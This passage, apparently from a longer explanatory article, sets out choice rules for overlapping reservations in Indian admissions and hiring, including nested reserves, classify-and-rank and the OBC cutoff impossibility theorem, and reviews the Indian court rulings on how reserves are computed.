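In the example with three places, the rule first selects the disabled woman, which raises *n* to one. It passes over the man without a disability, who cannot fill a guaranteed place. It then selects the woman without a disability, which raises *n* to two because the disabled woman can now count toward the disability guarantee. The disabled man cannot raise *n* further, so the last place goes to the man without a disability. The rule works because it does not tie the disabled woman to one guarantee when it selects her.

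Selecting high-ranked people early never reduces the number of guaranteed places the authority can fill. Suppose five people can each fill a different guaranteed place, and so can another group of six. The authority can then add at least one of the six to the five and still give everyone a different place, though some of the five may have to switch guarantees. Mathematicians call a structure with this property a matroid. David Gale proved in 1968 that picking the best available element at each step gives the best overall result in any matroid.

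Using this result, Sönmez and Yenmez prove that their rule does at least as well on merit as any other rule that fills as many guaranteed places as possible. Under this standard, which economists call Gale dominance, the best person their rule selects ranks at least as high as the other rule's best, the second-best at least as high as the other rule's second-best, and so on.

For places in a single vertical category, it is the only rule that satisfies maximal accommodation, no justified envy and no waste. To add vertical reservations, the authority applies it first to the open places and then to each category's reserved places. The resulting rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms when each person counts once. Applicants still cannot gain by hiding a category or trait.

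The single-category rule also suits deferred acceptance. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences and Their Applications* (2025) derives the rule by maximising a function with a discrete form of concavity. The rule therefore has the substitutes property and never selects fewer people when the pool grows.

Counting each person toward only one guarantee can hurt applicants who have none. If Arun, Devi, Bina and Chand all applied, employer X would hire Devi as a disabled person and Bina as a woman. Arun's result no longer depends on whether Devi applies, but only because the two guarantees now take up both posts and he is rejected either way.

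### One reserve inside another

Aygün and Turhan show that an authority can safely count people towards every guarantee if the groups are nested, meaning that for any two groups, either they share no members or one contains the other. For example, India's 2016 disability law reserves four per cent of places for disabled people, including one per cent for people with blindness or low vision and one per cent for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Tamil Nadu's public service commission also reserves places for poor widows within those for women.

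Their *hierarchical choice rule* starts with the innermost groups. Suppose there are 100 posts, four of them reserved for disabled people, and one of those four for someone who is blind or has low vision. The authority first selects the highest-ranked applicant in the blind or low-vision group. That person also counts as disabled, so the authority then selects the three highest-ranked remaining disabled applicants. It fills the other 96 posts by rank.

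This avoids the problem with Devi because it never takes two people to meet the guarantees that one person met. If the selected blind applicant withdraws, the next blind applicant can meet both guarantees. If there is no other blind applicant, the inner guarantee lapses and the next disabled applicant takes the post. In either case, at most one new person gets in, and nobody else loses a post.

Aygün and Turhan prove that the rule has the substitutes property and never selects fewer people from a larger pool. They assume that the inner reserves together are no larger than the reserve that contains them, and that the outermost reserves together fit within the available places. Under the same assumptions, the selected group Gale-dominates every other group that meets the guarantees. They prove this by starting with any other such group and replacing its members with higher-ranked applicants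 one at a time, without breaking a guarantee, until they reach the selected group.

With nested groups, the method of counting changes how many people the law protects. If the blind applicant counts towards both guarantees, the authority needs only four disabled people for the 100 posts. If each person counts once, it needs five, because the blind applicant no longer counts towards the four. The reserve for deaf people would raise this to six. Aygün and Turhan argue that the statute describes the smaller reserves as part of the four per cent, so counting each person once in effect turns them into additional reserves.

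An authority that counts each person toward only one reserve could try to fix this by announcing one place for a blind person and three for disabled people generally. But if no blind person applied, only three disabled people would be guaranteed places, compared with four under the nested reserve.

Any group of applicants that meets the guarantees when each person counts once also meets them when a person can count towards several guarantees. Counting people several times therefore gives the authority more groups to choose from, and the best of them ranks at least as high. Aygün and Turhan conclude that counting once does more for the protected groups but lowers merit somewhat. Their comparison concerns only the minimum number of beneficiaries. If many disabled applicants have high scores, both methods may select far more than the minimum.

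Aygün and Turhan also drop the assumption that applicants are indifferent between open and reserved places. Some applicants avoid reserved places because of stigma, while others want the scholarships and fee waivers that can come with them. Suppose an applicant from a reserved category would rather have an open place at college B than a reserved place at college A. If she lists A first and declares her category, the Indian system considers her for a reserved place at A before it considers her for B. She may therefore do better by hiding her category, even though declaring it would not make her lose a place at A.

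Aygün and Turhan propose letting applicants rank each combination of college and kind of place. With these rankings, a generalised form of deferred acceptance is stable, strategy-proof and free of justified envy when the reserves are nested.

### Reserves that rank people differently

The rules so far use one ranking for all the places at a school or employer. *Overlapping Reserves Without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) studies reserves that each have their own ranking. In the Indian state of Kerala, for example, engineering colleges rank applicants for sports places by sporting achievement, and some of these applicants also qualify for a community reserve that ranks applicants by academic results.

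In the simplest example, a school has two places, one reserved for a disadvantaged student and one for a high-achieving student. Three students apply. The first qualifies for both reserves and is top of both rankings, the second qualifies only as disadvantaged, and the third only as high-achieving. The first student will certainly get in. If she takes the place for disadvantaged students, the third student gets the other one. Otherwise, the second student gets in.

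Both outcomes fill every reserved place and respect both rankings. If the two reserves shared a ranking, the school could admit whichever of the other two students ranked higher. Because the rankings are separate, it has no common measure for comparing them.

Doğan and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that no single auxiliary ranking of all students works in general for choosing between such outcomes. A school using such a ranking would select the outcome that Gale-dominates the others on it. To prove the result, they construct six schools such that every possible ranking fails at one of them.

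A school has four places, two for each of two reserves, and six students apply. Two qualify for both reserves and rank above the others in each. Of the other four, two qualify only for the first reserve and two only for the second. If the school fills every reserved place and respects its rankings, the two students who qualify for both always get in. If they both use the same reserve, the remaining places go to the two students who qualify only for the other reserve. If they use one place in each, the remaining places go to the higher-ranked student of each pair.

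Now take any auxiliary ranking, and call the remaining four students A, B, C and D in the order in which it ranks them. There are three ways to split four students into pairs, and the construction includes two schools for each, with opposite rankings inside the pairs. At one of the schools, A and D therefore share a reserve that ranks D above A, while B and C share the other. This school has three options:

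- It can admit A and D. They do not dominate B and C, because C ranks above D.
- It can admit B and C. They do not dominate A and D, because A ranks above B.
- It can admit D together with B or C, depending on which of the two their reserve prefers. This pair does not dominate A and D, because neither B nor C ranks above A.

The auxiliary ranking therefore cannot identify a best option at this school. It may work at other schools, but the theorem shows that no ranking works in every case.

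### How classify-and-rank proceeds

The solution that Doğan and colleagues propose, called *classify-and-rank*, requires two decisions from the authority in advance. It groups the reserves into classes, where reserves may share a class only if they rank people by the same criterion. It also sets a processing order for the classes and for the reserves within each class. The school then works through three stages:

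1. It takes the classes in order and goes down each class's ranking. It commits a student to a class only if the commitments so far still allow it to fill as many reserved places as possible.
2. It assigns each of these students to a particular reserve within the class, using the same kind of test.
3. It fills any remaining places by the ranking for open places. Reserved places that no eligible student can fill become open.

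The test in the first stage prevents the school from leaving a reserved place empty that it could have filled. Suppose only two students apply to the school with one disadvantaged and one high-achieving place. The top student qualifies for both reserves, and the other only for the disadvantaged one. If the school fills the disadvantaged place first and gives it to the top student, nobody is left for the high-achieving place. Classify-and-rank passes over her for the disadvantaged place because giving it to her would leave the other place empty. The other student takes the disadvantaged place, and she takes the high-achieving one.

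Grouping can change who gets in when reserves use the same ranking. In a variation on the three-student example, both reserves rank first the student who qualifies for both, then the disadvantaged student, then the high-achieving student. If the school processes the reserves separately, with the disadvantaged reserve first, the student who qualifies for both takes that place and the high-achieving student gets the other, despite being ranked last. If the reserves share a class, the school first selects the two highest-ranked students who can fill the places and then decides which reserve each of them uses, so the disadvantaged student gets in instead of the high-achieving student.

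Reversing the processing order would also have helped her here, but that does not always work. Doğan and colleagues give an example with three reserves and two possible pools of applicants, in which no single order of processing the reserves separately matches the results of grouping for both pools. Grouping suits an authority that treats the places as interchangeable for anyone eligible, while separate classes may be better if each reserve is meant to serve its own constituency.

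When schools use these choice rules in deferred acceptance, the mechanism is strategy-proof and wastes no places. It respects each reserve's ranking and prevents justified complaints between students competing within a class. No eligible student misses out on a school she prefers if admitting her would let the school fill more reserved places. If all places share one ranking and all reserves form one class, classify-and-rank selects the same people as the meritorious horizontal rule.

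Doğan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem by adding the requirement that the mechanism respect the order of the classes. A school must then admit a student through an earlier class if it can do so without displacing a higher-ranked student from that class, changing who gets in through the classes before it, or filling fewer reserved places. The authority still has to choose the classes and their order, but once it has, every mechanism with all the required properties sends each student to the same school.

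### Why the order remains a policy choice

Doğan and colleagues examine whether an authority could avoid choosing an order by deciding each conflict on its merits. They consider a school with two reserves and no open places. The basic conflict involves three students, one who qualifies for both reserves and two who qualify for one each.

Suppose that, in such conflicts, a rule always assigns the student who qualifies for both reserves to the same one. Suppose also that it fills as many reserved places as possible, respects both rankings, and gives the same assignment if a rejected student withdraws or a student loses an eligibility that the assignment did not use. Then, in every pool, the rule selects the same people as classify-and-rank with one of the two possible orders. An authority that wants to treat like conflicts alike is therefore choosing an order, even if it doesn't write one down.

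Processing the disadvantaged reserve first fills some of its places with students who qualify for both reserves, which leaves more high-achieving places for students who are not disadvantaged. Doğan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed pool of applicants, putting one reserve first never reduces access to reserved places for students who qualify only for the other, and may increase it. An official who processes the disadvantaged reserve first to help disadvantaged students may therefore harm those who qualify only for that reserve.

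The proof assumes that each reserve forms its own class. It covers only reserved places, and if the school also has open places, the order can change who competes for those too. The theorem does not predict who gains overall when there are several schools, although admissions data from Chile show broadly the same pattern.

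## Legal requirements that cannot all be met

Most of the theorems so far identify a rule that meets a given set of requirements, but for some sets no such rule exists. Indian universities may have faced such a set in 2008. A 2006 statute reserves 27 per cent of the places in centrally run universities and colleges for students from the Other Backward Classes (OBC), which are mostly castes that the government considers socially and educationally backward but that are not Scheduled Castes. By then, the Supreme Court had also limited how far OBC students' marks could fall below other students' marks.

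Aygün and Turhan formalise the Court's requirements one judgment at a time. They begin with three principles that they trace to *Indra Sawhney*, a 1992 judgment. The top scorers get the open places, nobody is left out while a lower scorer holds a place open to both, and no reserved place stays empty while an eligible member of the category has no place. Only the rule of filling the open places first satisfies all three principles.

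### The 2008 limit on marks

In April 2008, five judges upheld the OBC reserve in *Ashoka Kumar Thakur*. Their joint order set no limit on marks. In a separate opinion, Justice Dalveer Bhandari recommended an OBC cutoff no more than 10 marks out of 100 below the general category's, with unfilled places going to other students. In another, Justice Arijit Pasayat asked the government to consider a cutoff and gave five grace marks as an example.

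P.V. Indiresan, one of the petitioners, asked the Court to turn both of Bhandari's points into directions. That October, in *P.V. Indiresan versus Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2008) set the maximum OBC cutoff at "10% below the cut-off marks of general category candidates". It added that institutions "may endeavour" to fill vacant OBC places with other eligible students.

The limit had changed from 10 marks to 10 per cent, which makes only a small difference. If the general cutoff is 80, the OBC limit is 70 under the first version and 72 under the second. The bigger problem was that the order did not define "cut-off marks".

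People often use the term for the score of the last applicant admitted. If the Court meant that, an OBC applicant could get a reserved place only by scoring close enough to the lowest scorer in an open place. Aygün and Turhan first add this requirement with a limit of 10 marks and no release of unfilled places. Again, only one rule meets all the requirements. It is the same as before, except that it ignores OBC applicants below the limit when filling the OBC places.

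This rule can leave many places empty. Suppose a college has one open place and two OBC places, and the applicants are a general-category student with 90 marks and two OBC students with 85 and 84. The limit is 80, so all three get in. If a general-category student with 100 marks also applies, she takes the open place, the limit rises to 90, and both OBC places stay empty.

### How releasing a place moves the limit

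Releasing the unfilled places would prevent this waste. But if a released place counts as an open place, filling it can lower the open cutoff, which also lowers the OBC limit. Someone who was ineligible for a reserved place may then become eligible when the college has already given the place away.

Aygün and Turhan use an example with one open place, one OBC place and three applicants: a general-category student with 100 marks, another with 90, and an OBC student with 89. The top scorer must get the open place, which leaves four possibilities for the other place.

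| Who gets the other place | Open cutoff | OBC limit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBC student, as a reserved place | 100 | 90 | She is below the limit |
| General-category student, as a released place | 90 | 80 | The OBC student is now eligible but has no place |
| OBC student, as a released place | 89 | 79 | A higher scorer has no place |
| Nobody | 100 | 90 | The place stays empty |

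This example proves their Theorem 2, which states that no assignment rule can always give the open places to the top scorers, respect scores among people eligible for the same place, fill the OBC places subject to the limit, and release any OBC places left over. For this pool of applicants, every possible assignment breaks at least one of these requirements.

A program that kept correcting its own result would never finish. It would reject the OBC student and give her place to the student with 90 marks, which would lower the limit to 80. It would then give the place back to her, which would raise the limit to 90 again, and the program would have to reject her again.

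The conflict arises only if the OBC student has a score from 80 to 89. If she had more than 90 marks, she could take the reserved place, and if she had fewer than 80, she would be below the limit even after the release. A university could therefore use these requirements for some time before an applicant pool made them contradictory. Replacing 10 marks with 10 per cent barely changes the range, which becomes 81 to 89.

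Giving OBC applicants a bonus does not solve the problem either. In the first version of a 2022 paper, Sönmez and Utku Ünver read the Court's directive as giving OBC applicants 10 extra marks when they compete for OBC places, in a competition open to everyone. *Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action* (Aygün and Turhan, 2023) showed that this can break the limit. In the example above, the bonus would raise the OBC student from 89 to 99, ahead of the student with 90. She would win the reserved place with an actual score 11 marks below the open cutoff.

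### A cutoff from the original open places

Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), a central university in New Delhi, avoided the contradiction by basing the cutoff only on the original open places. In the example, JNU would give the released place to the student with 90 marks, but the open cutoff would stay at 100 and the OBC limit at 90, so the OBC student would remain ineligible.

This procedure violates the substitutes property. In another example from Aygün and Turhan, a college has one open place, one for the Scheduled Castes and one for OBC students. The limit is 20 marks below the open cutoff.

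| Applicant | Without a fourth applicant | With a general-category applicant who has 40 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste, 30 marks | Open place | Scheduled Caste place |
| General category, 20 marks | Rejected | Released OBC place |
| OBC, 10 marks | OBC place | Rejected |

The newcomer takes the open place and raises the OBC limit from 10 to 20. The OBC student is then ineligible, and the general-category student with 20 marks gets in because a stronger competitor applied. A central admissions system based on deferred acceptance therefore could not safely use this rule.

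JNU used its procedure for admissions in 2008–09 and 2009–10. According to *P.V. Indiresan vs Union of India* (Raveendran, 2011), many OBC places apparently went to other students as a result. In June 2010, the university's deans decided to base the OBC limit on a minimum mark announced in advance. A students' association threatened contempt proceedings, and the university's lawyers advised it to keep the old procedure, so the deans reversed their decision in July.

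Two OBC students then sued. In September 2010, Justice Endlaw of the Delhi High Court ruled in their favour, and Indiresan appealed to the Supreme Court.

### The Supreme Court defines "cut-off"

Raveendran, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, illustrated the dispute with the example of a college that has 100 places, of which 50 are open and 27 are for OBC students. The minimum mark is 50 for the general category and 45 for OBC applicants. The last open place goes to someone with 80 marks. Fifteen OBC applicants win open places. Of the 75 OBC applicants who remain, 20 have 72 to 79 marks and 55 have 46 to 71.

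If the limit is 10 per cent below the last open score, only the 20 applicants with at least 72 marks are eligible, and the college releases seven OBC places. If the limit depends on the minimum marks, all 75 are eligible and the best 27 of them fill the reserve. (If the college also counted released places towards the open cutoff, and the last of the seven went to someone with 77 marks, the limit would fall to 69.3. Any OBC applicant with 70 or 71 marks would then become eligible for a place that the college had already given away.)

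The Court found that judges, universities and a government committee had sometimes used the term to mean the score of the last person admitted and sometimes the minimum mark that an applicant needed. It concluded that the 2008 order concerned minimum marks set before admissions began. If the general minimum is 50, the OBC minimum cannot be lower than 45. A college may convert an OBC place only when no remaining OBC applicant has the minimum mark.

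Once eligibility is fixed in advance, filling a released place can no longer change who was eligible for it. In the example with three applicants, the OBC student with 89 marks would easily meet any ordinary minimum and would get the reserved place. The Court removed the contradiction by defining one term, and did not have to decide how much academic selectivity was worth giving up for a fuller OBC reserve.

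The ruling still affected both goals. The old procedure had kept the marks of the two groups fairly close together. After the ruling, a college with minimums of 50 and 45 could admit an OBC student with 46 marks while its last open place went to someone with 80. Aygün and Turhan prove that the JNU procedure and the 2011 reading select the same number of people if both fill released places last. But whenever JNU's limit is at least as high as the fixed minimum, the JNU procedure selects either the same people or a higher-scoring group.

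That condition probably holds at most selective institutions. In the 2025 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, for example, candidates needed at least 74 of 360 marks to enter the common ranking and 66 to enter the OBC ranking, but many courses required far higher scores.

Raveendran also reasoned that JNU's procedure was "arbitrary and discriminatory" because applicants could not know the limit when they applied. An OBC applicant with 70 per cent could be ineligible even though the announced minimum was 40. This objection would apply to any limit that depends on who else applies, including one that causes no logical contradiction.

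Indiresan had also argued that OBC students who win open places should count towards the 27 per cent, which would have brought the over-and-above reserve closer to a minimum guarantee. The Court left that question for another case. Bhandari had wanted a government committee to consider OBC cutoffs. In *Cut Off Marks for OBC Students* (2012), the Ministry of Human Resource Development told Parliament that it had not set one up, and cited the 2011 ruling.

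### When to fill the released places

The ruling does not specify where released places belong in the processing order. Suppose a college has three open places and reserves one for the Scheduled Castes, one for the Scheduled Tribes and two for OBC students. Only one eligible OBC student applies, so the college releases the other OBC place. It can fill this place after all the others, or add it to the open places and start the selection again. Aygün and Turhan compare the results.

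| Kind of place | Released place filled last | Released place added to the open places |
|---|---|---|
| Open | General 100, general 99, general 98 | General 100, general 99, general 98, Scheduled Caste 97 |
| Scheduled Caste | Scheduled Caste 97 | Scheduled Caste 83 |
| Scheduled Tribe | Scheduled Tribe 84 | Scheduled Tribe 84 |
| OBC | OBC 85 | OBC 85 |
| Released | General 96 | None |

If the released place is filled last, a general-category student with 96 marks is admitted. If it is added to the open places instead, the stronger Scheduled Caste student moves into one of them, and the reserved place goes to a Scheduled Caste student with 83 marks.

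Aygün and Turhan prove that, of all the fixed ways to distribute released places through the processing order, filling them last always selects the highest-scoring group. The key step is to show that everyone the college would have selected without releasing any places still gets in, no matter when it fills the released places, although some may hold a different kind of place. Each released place can therefore add at most one person, and filling the released places last adds the highest scorers who remain.

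Filling the released OBC place last has a further advantage if the weaker Scheduled Caste student does not apply, because it would use all seven places. Adding the OBC place to the open ones would leave the Scheduled Caste place empty, since Indian colleges generally may not release Scheduled Caste places, and would still reject the student with 96 marks.

Aygün and Turhan recommend filling released places last because Indian courts have emphasised academic standards. This order favours the highest scorers among the remaining applicants, and in the example the Scheduled Castes lose a place. A government that cared more about admitting members of all the reserved categories might reasonably choose the other order. If OBC eligibility is fixed in advance, both orders have the substitutes property and never select fewer people from a larger pool, so deferred acceptance works with either.

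### The engineering colleges' repeated runs

India's engineering colleges add released places to the open ones. *Centralized Admissions for Engineering Colleges in India*, by Baswana, Chakrabarti and colleagues, describes the joint admissions process they designed for more than 500 programmes at 80 universities. The process covered about 39,000 places and more than a million candidates by the time of *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019), a technical report on the system.

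The system first runs deferred acceptance with the original numbers of places. It then converts any vacant OBC places into open places and runs the algorithm again for all applicants. This can create new vacancies, because some OBC students who held reserved places may now win open ones. The system therefore repeats the process until no OBC place is vacant. The designers could do this without changing their core software.

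They had proposed a single run, in which all other applicants would rank below the OBC applicants for each OBC place. Aygün and Turhan report that the authorities refused because they feared that the open cutoff might fall below the OBC cutoff. Suppose one open place and two OBC places are available to a general-category student with 100 marks, an OBC student with 97 and a general-category student with 96. A single run would give the OBC student a reserved place and the student with 96 marks the other reserved place. If the authorities counted that last place as open, they would have to publish an open cutoff of 96 and an OBC cutoff of 97.

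With repeated runs, all three students end up in open places, so there is no OBC cutoff to publish. Both methods admit the same people here, but in the larger example the choice of method determines whether the student with 96 marks or the one with 83 is admitted. A preference about how published cutoffs should look can therefore change who gets a place.

The impossibility theorem would still apply to repeated runs if OBC eligibility depended on the latest open cutoff. In the example with marks of 100, 90 and 89, the system would convert the OBC place and then stop, leaving the OBC student newly eligible but without a place. Fixing the minimum marks before the first run prevents this.

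### Who may take a released place

The judges described unfilled OBC places in different ways. The 2011 ruling used the phrase "general category seats", but Bhandari had referred to "general category students" and the 2008 order to "other eligible students". The engineering colleges open these places to everyone, as Aygün and Turhan think the Court intended.

A college that took "general category students" literally could penalise applicants for declaring their group, as Aygün and Turhan found in earlier research. Suppose it has one open place, one for the Scheduled Castes and one for OBC students, but no OBC student applies. The applicants are a general-category student with 100 marks, two Scheduled Caste students with 95 and 90, and a general-category student with 85. The top two scorers take the open place and the Scheduled Caste place. If only general-category students can compete for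 the unfilled OBC place, it goes to the student with 85 marks rather than the Scheduled Caste student with 90.

The Scheduled Caste student with 90 marks has justified envy. She would have won the place if she had not declared her caste. India's 1995 procedure for the women's guarantee had the same flaw, and opening the places to everyone corrects it in both cases.

### Releasing a place after applicants have chosen

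The Delhi High Court had to decide whether a judge could release a reserved place after admissions had begun. Aditi Panwar, a general-category doctor, wanted the only radiodiagnosis place at a government hospital in Panchkula. It was reserved for OBC candidates, but none had passed the exam in that subject. Panwar listed it as her first choice anyway, received her second choice at a private hospital and turned that down. In June 2025, a judge ordered the examinations board to convert the place to the general category and offer it by rank to everyone who had listed it.

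Aygün and Turhan cite the appeal decision of 18 May 2026 as confirming the 2011 rule, but the two appeal judges disagreed with each other. In *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar*, Shukla (2026) relied on the 2011 ruling and supported the release, but by the central government rather than the board. Shukla also cited a case in which the Himachal Pradesh High Court had extended release to Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe places. Justice C. Hari Shankar replied that a court cannot order a release unless a statute or a binding government instruction provides for it. The board also planned to move unfilled places to another admissions pool, and Hari Shankar expected the place in this case to remain available to an OBC doctor there.

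The case went to a third judge. In *National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences versus Dr. Aditi Panwar*, Mehta (2026) ruled against Panwar on 29 July, holding that courts cannot order the release of places once the board has published its list and candidates have submitted their choices. Doctors who ranked above Panwar might have wanted the Panchkula place but left it off their lists because they believed it was closed to them. Mehta nevertheless ordered that in future, whenever too few members of a category pass the exam, the board must seek state approval to release places before candidates choose.

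An early release cannot deal with every vacancy because some arise only later, for instance when eligible candidates prefer other hospitals. Many institutions handle these vacancies in extra rounds months after the main one. *Designing Direct Matching Mechanism for India with Comprehensive Affirmative Action* (2020) proposes building the release into each institution's choice rule so that one round can allocate all places. If the authority announces this rule beforehand, applicants know they can list a reserved place and may receive it if no eligible member of the group takes it.

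## Indian court rulings on how reserves are computed

Indian courts have ruled on much more than unfilled OBC places. Most of the selection procedure that authorities now follow comes from a handful of judgments, beginning in 1992. Several of these filled a gap or corrected a misreading left by an earlier one.

### Two kinds of reservation, and a first procedure

In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a reserve for backward classes in central government jobs by six votes to three. The judges introduced the terms vertical and horizontal reservation, and held that members of the Scheduled Castes who win open posts on merit "will not be counted against the quota reserved for Scheduled Castes". *Supplement to "Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations"* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2022) reprints the passages that matter for computation alongside the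 later rulings.

The judges were vaguer about horizontal reservation. In their example of a 3 per cent reserve for disabled people, a person selected through the reserve would go into the quota for his own category "by making necessary adjustments". They did not explain what those adjustments were.

Three years later, in *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995), the Court set out a procedure in which officials fill the places by rank and then make replacements wherever a horizontal group has too few members. The judges also recommended dividing each horizontal reserve among the vertical categories in advance. Suppose half of 100 posts are open and the law guarantees 20 posts to women. If officials count across the whole list, 20 women in reserved places satisfy the guarantee even when men hold all 50 open places. Women must get at least ten of the open places if officials divide the guarantee proportionally.

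The trouble seems to have come from the wording of the requirement that officials place the additional people "against their respective social reservation categories". On that reading, a Scheduled Caste woman could fill a woman's place only among the Scheduled Caste places, so only women from the general category could fill the women's share of the open places.

In *Rajesh Kumar Daria* (2007), the Court illustrated the adjustment with 19 Scheduled Caste posts, four of them guaranteed to women. If the top 19 candidates include only two women, the next two women replace two candidates at the bottom of the list. If the top 19 include more than four women, all of them stay. The procedure is specific enough to program, but the example covers only one vertical category, so it did not show who could fill the women's places among the open posts.

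### Opposite answers to the same complaint

Under the 1995 procedure, a woman from a reserved category who lost an open post to a lower-scoring woman from the general category had no legal grounds to challenge the decision. Sönmez and Yenmez counted 2,067 cases in India's higher courts that mentioned horizontal reservation by mid-2021, and the disputes in their supplement show that the outcomes were unpredictable.

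| High court | What the authority did with open women's posts | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan, March 2013 | Let women from reserved categories take them | General-category women | Court told the state to stop |
| Rajasthan, July 2013 | Let women from reserved categories take them | A general-category woman | Dismissed, because the OBC women had higher marks |
| Bombay, 2016 | Kept them for general-category women | A Scheduled Caste woman who outscored two winners | Court ruled for her |
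| Bombay, 2017 | Kept them for general-category women | A woman with a very similar complaint | Dismissed |

In the second of these cases, the woman who sued ranked 184th on the merit list, and the last OBC woman appointed ranked 125th. The judges saw no basis for her complaint. Yet the 1995 procedure entitled her to object, and another bench of the same court had accepted that argument four months earlier. Sönmez and Yenmez think many judges found it hard to believe that a procedure laid down by the Supreme Court could allow justified envy.

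A dispute over more than 4,000 police posts in Uttar Pradesh concerned only whether the women held open or reserved places. So few women had applied that all of them got posts. The state put them all in open places, including the OBC and Scheduled Caste women, which left more reserved places for men from those groups. In March 2016, a judge of the Allahabad High Court held that the state and its recruitment board had "played fraud on the principles enshrined in the Constitution". The state appealed to keep its method and lost, though the method was correct under the rule that the Supreme Court endorsed four years later.

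Some applicants tried to stay eligible for open places under a horizontal guarantee by not declaring their caste. In a 2017 case, the employer asked two such applicants for their school-leaving certificates, learned their caste and refused to consider them for those places. The Bombay High Court dismissed their petition. In another case, Maharashtra's public service commission relied on an official instruction not to recommend women from reserved categories for open posts, even if they had applied as open candidates. Another applicant declared her category when three posts were reserved for it. The authority later withdrew those posts, but a tribunal still refused to let her compete for an open place under a horizontal guarantee.

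Jharkhand's public service commission made a different mistake with applicants' declarations. In *Supriya Rana vs The State Of Jharkhand* (Shankar, 2026), two applicants had named their backward class in one column of the form but answered "No" in the next, which asked whether they were claiming reservation. The commission treated them as unreserved candidates. The High Court ordered it to consider them for reserved posts, but only for that advertisement, because the court was following an earlier order on almost identical facts. The order does not cover applicants who filled in the form the same way but did not go to court.

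Court judgments are limited evidence of how often these errors occur. The figure of 2,067 counts cases that mention a term, not mistakes, and nobody has compared it with the number of recruitments in the same years. To sue, an applicant needs time, money, and knowledge of the marks and category of someone who was selected ahead of her. Sönmez and Yenmez cite a 2006 policy brief which found that members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes faced "insurmountable obstacles" when seeking justice over discrimination. The people most exposed to these errors may well be underrepresented in the law reports, though the cases cannot establish by how much.

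### Gujarat's numbered steps

In August 2020, the Gujarat High Court took the unusual step of writing out the procedure for computing reserves as numbered steps with figures, in *Tamannaben Ashokbhai Desai*. In its example, 51 posts are open, 12 are reserved for the Scheduled Castes, and a third of the posts in each group are reserved for women.

1. Rank all the candidates by merit, and give the open posts to the top 51.
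2. Count the women among them. If there are ten instead of the required 17, remove the seven lowest-ranked men and add the next seven women on the full list, whatever their category.
3. Give the Scheduled Caste posts to the 12 highest-ranked remaining members of those castes, including any men removed in the previous step.
4. Check that four of the 12 are women, and make the same kind of replacement if they are not.
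5. Do the same for each of the other reserved categories.

The judges also said that if there are too few Scheduled Caste women, Scheduled Caste men take the unfilled places. If there are too few men as well, the authority carries the remaining places forward, unless a rule allows it to convert them into open ones.

The judges' key words, "category does not matter", are in brackets in the second step. Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed this two-step rule in 2019.

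The Supreme Court endorsed these steps that December in *Saurav Yadav*. OBC women who had applied to the Uttar Pradesh police complained that the state had shut them out of the open women's posts and appointed women with lower marks. The three judges agreed and ordered the state to offer jobs to the OBC women who had outscored the last general-category woman appointed, but they let the women already appointed stay. They added that when a Scheduled Tribe woman moves to an open women's post, the next woman on the Scheduled Tribe waiting list gets the post she leaves.

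Justice S. Ravindra Bhat wrote in a supplementary opinion that the open category is not a quota and "is open to all". Five years later, the Supreme Court applied this principle to another court.

### The Rajasthan shortlist

*Rajasthan High Court & Anr. vs. Rajat Yadav & Ors* (Datta, 2025) concerned the high court's own hiring. In August 2022 the court advertised 2,756 posts for junior judicial assistants and clerks. Applicants took a written test worth 300 marks. Those who scored high enough would take a typing test worth another 100, and the court would rank them by their total marks.

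The court's administrators planned to call five candidates to the typing test for every vacancy, and they made a separate shortlist for each category.

| Shortlist | Posts | Candidates called | Cutoff in the written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,077 | 5,385 | 196.3 |
| Other Backward Classes | 459 | 2,295 | 230.4 |
| Economically weaker sections | 286 | 1,431 | 224.5 |
| More Backward Classes | 136 | 680 | 203.4 |
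| Scheduled Castes | 416 | 2,081 | 202.4 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 370 | 1,850 | 192.1 |

An OBC applicant with 220 marks was eliminated, while a general-category applicant with 197 advanced to the typing test. The administrators had kept all reserved-category applicants off the General list, regardless of their scores.

The problem was visible in the published cutoffs, because four of the five main reserved lists had higher cutoffs than the open list. This cannot happen if the open list is open to everyone and filled by rank. Every eligible person above its cutoff would then be on it, leaving only people with lower marks for the other lists.

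The administrators did not dispute that open posts were open to applicants from every category, but they argued that this principle applied only when they drew up the final merit list. Applicants needed a typing score to appear on that list, and the administrators had already eliminated the OBC applicants with 197 to 230 marks before the typing test. The final competition for open posts would therefore have included OBC candidates from the very top of the written test and general-category candidates with much lower marks, but not the OBC applicants in between. It is impossible to say how many of those applicants would have won open posts, because the typing test could still have changed the order.

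Rajat Yadav and others sued in May 2023, nine days after the results came out. That September, two judges of the same High Court ruled against its administrators, who appealed to the Supreme Court.

The administrators mainly argued that the applicants would benefit twice, by moving from their reserved category to the open one after the written test and again in the final list. They said that precedent allowed this "migration" only once. They relied on *Chattar Singh*, a 1996 ruling that candidates from reserved categories could not use a preliminary exam to claim open places.

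Justice Dipankar Datta, writing for two judges, replied that the argument rested on a miscount of benefits. An applicant who beats the General cutoff in the written test, and again on total marks, has not used a reservation at either stage, so the number of benefits is zero. Datta wrote that "open" "connotes nothing but 'open'", and he rejected the word "migration" because these candidates had been in the open competition from the start.

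The administrators also argued that people who take part in a selection cannot challenge its rules after losing. Datta answered that nobody objected to the separate lists for each category, which the advertisement had announced. But the advertisement did not mention that applicants from reserved categories would be kept off the General list even when they outscored the people on it.

Under the judgment, a recruiter with 100 open posts should instead begin by shortlisting the top 500 candidates from all categories, and only then make the reserved lists from the remaining candidates. After the second test, the recruiter ranks the candidates again by total marks. A Scheduled Caste candidate from the open shortlist who ranks in the top 100 gets an open post. If she ranks lower, she can still compete for a Scheduled Caste post despite having been on the open shortlist. The shortlists therefore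 follow the same over-and-above principle as the posts.

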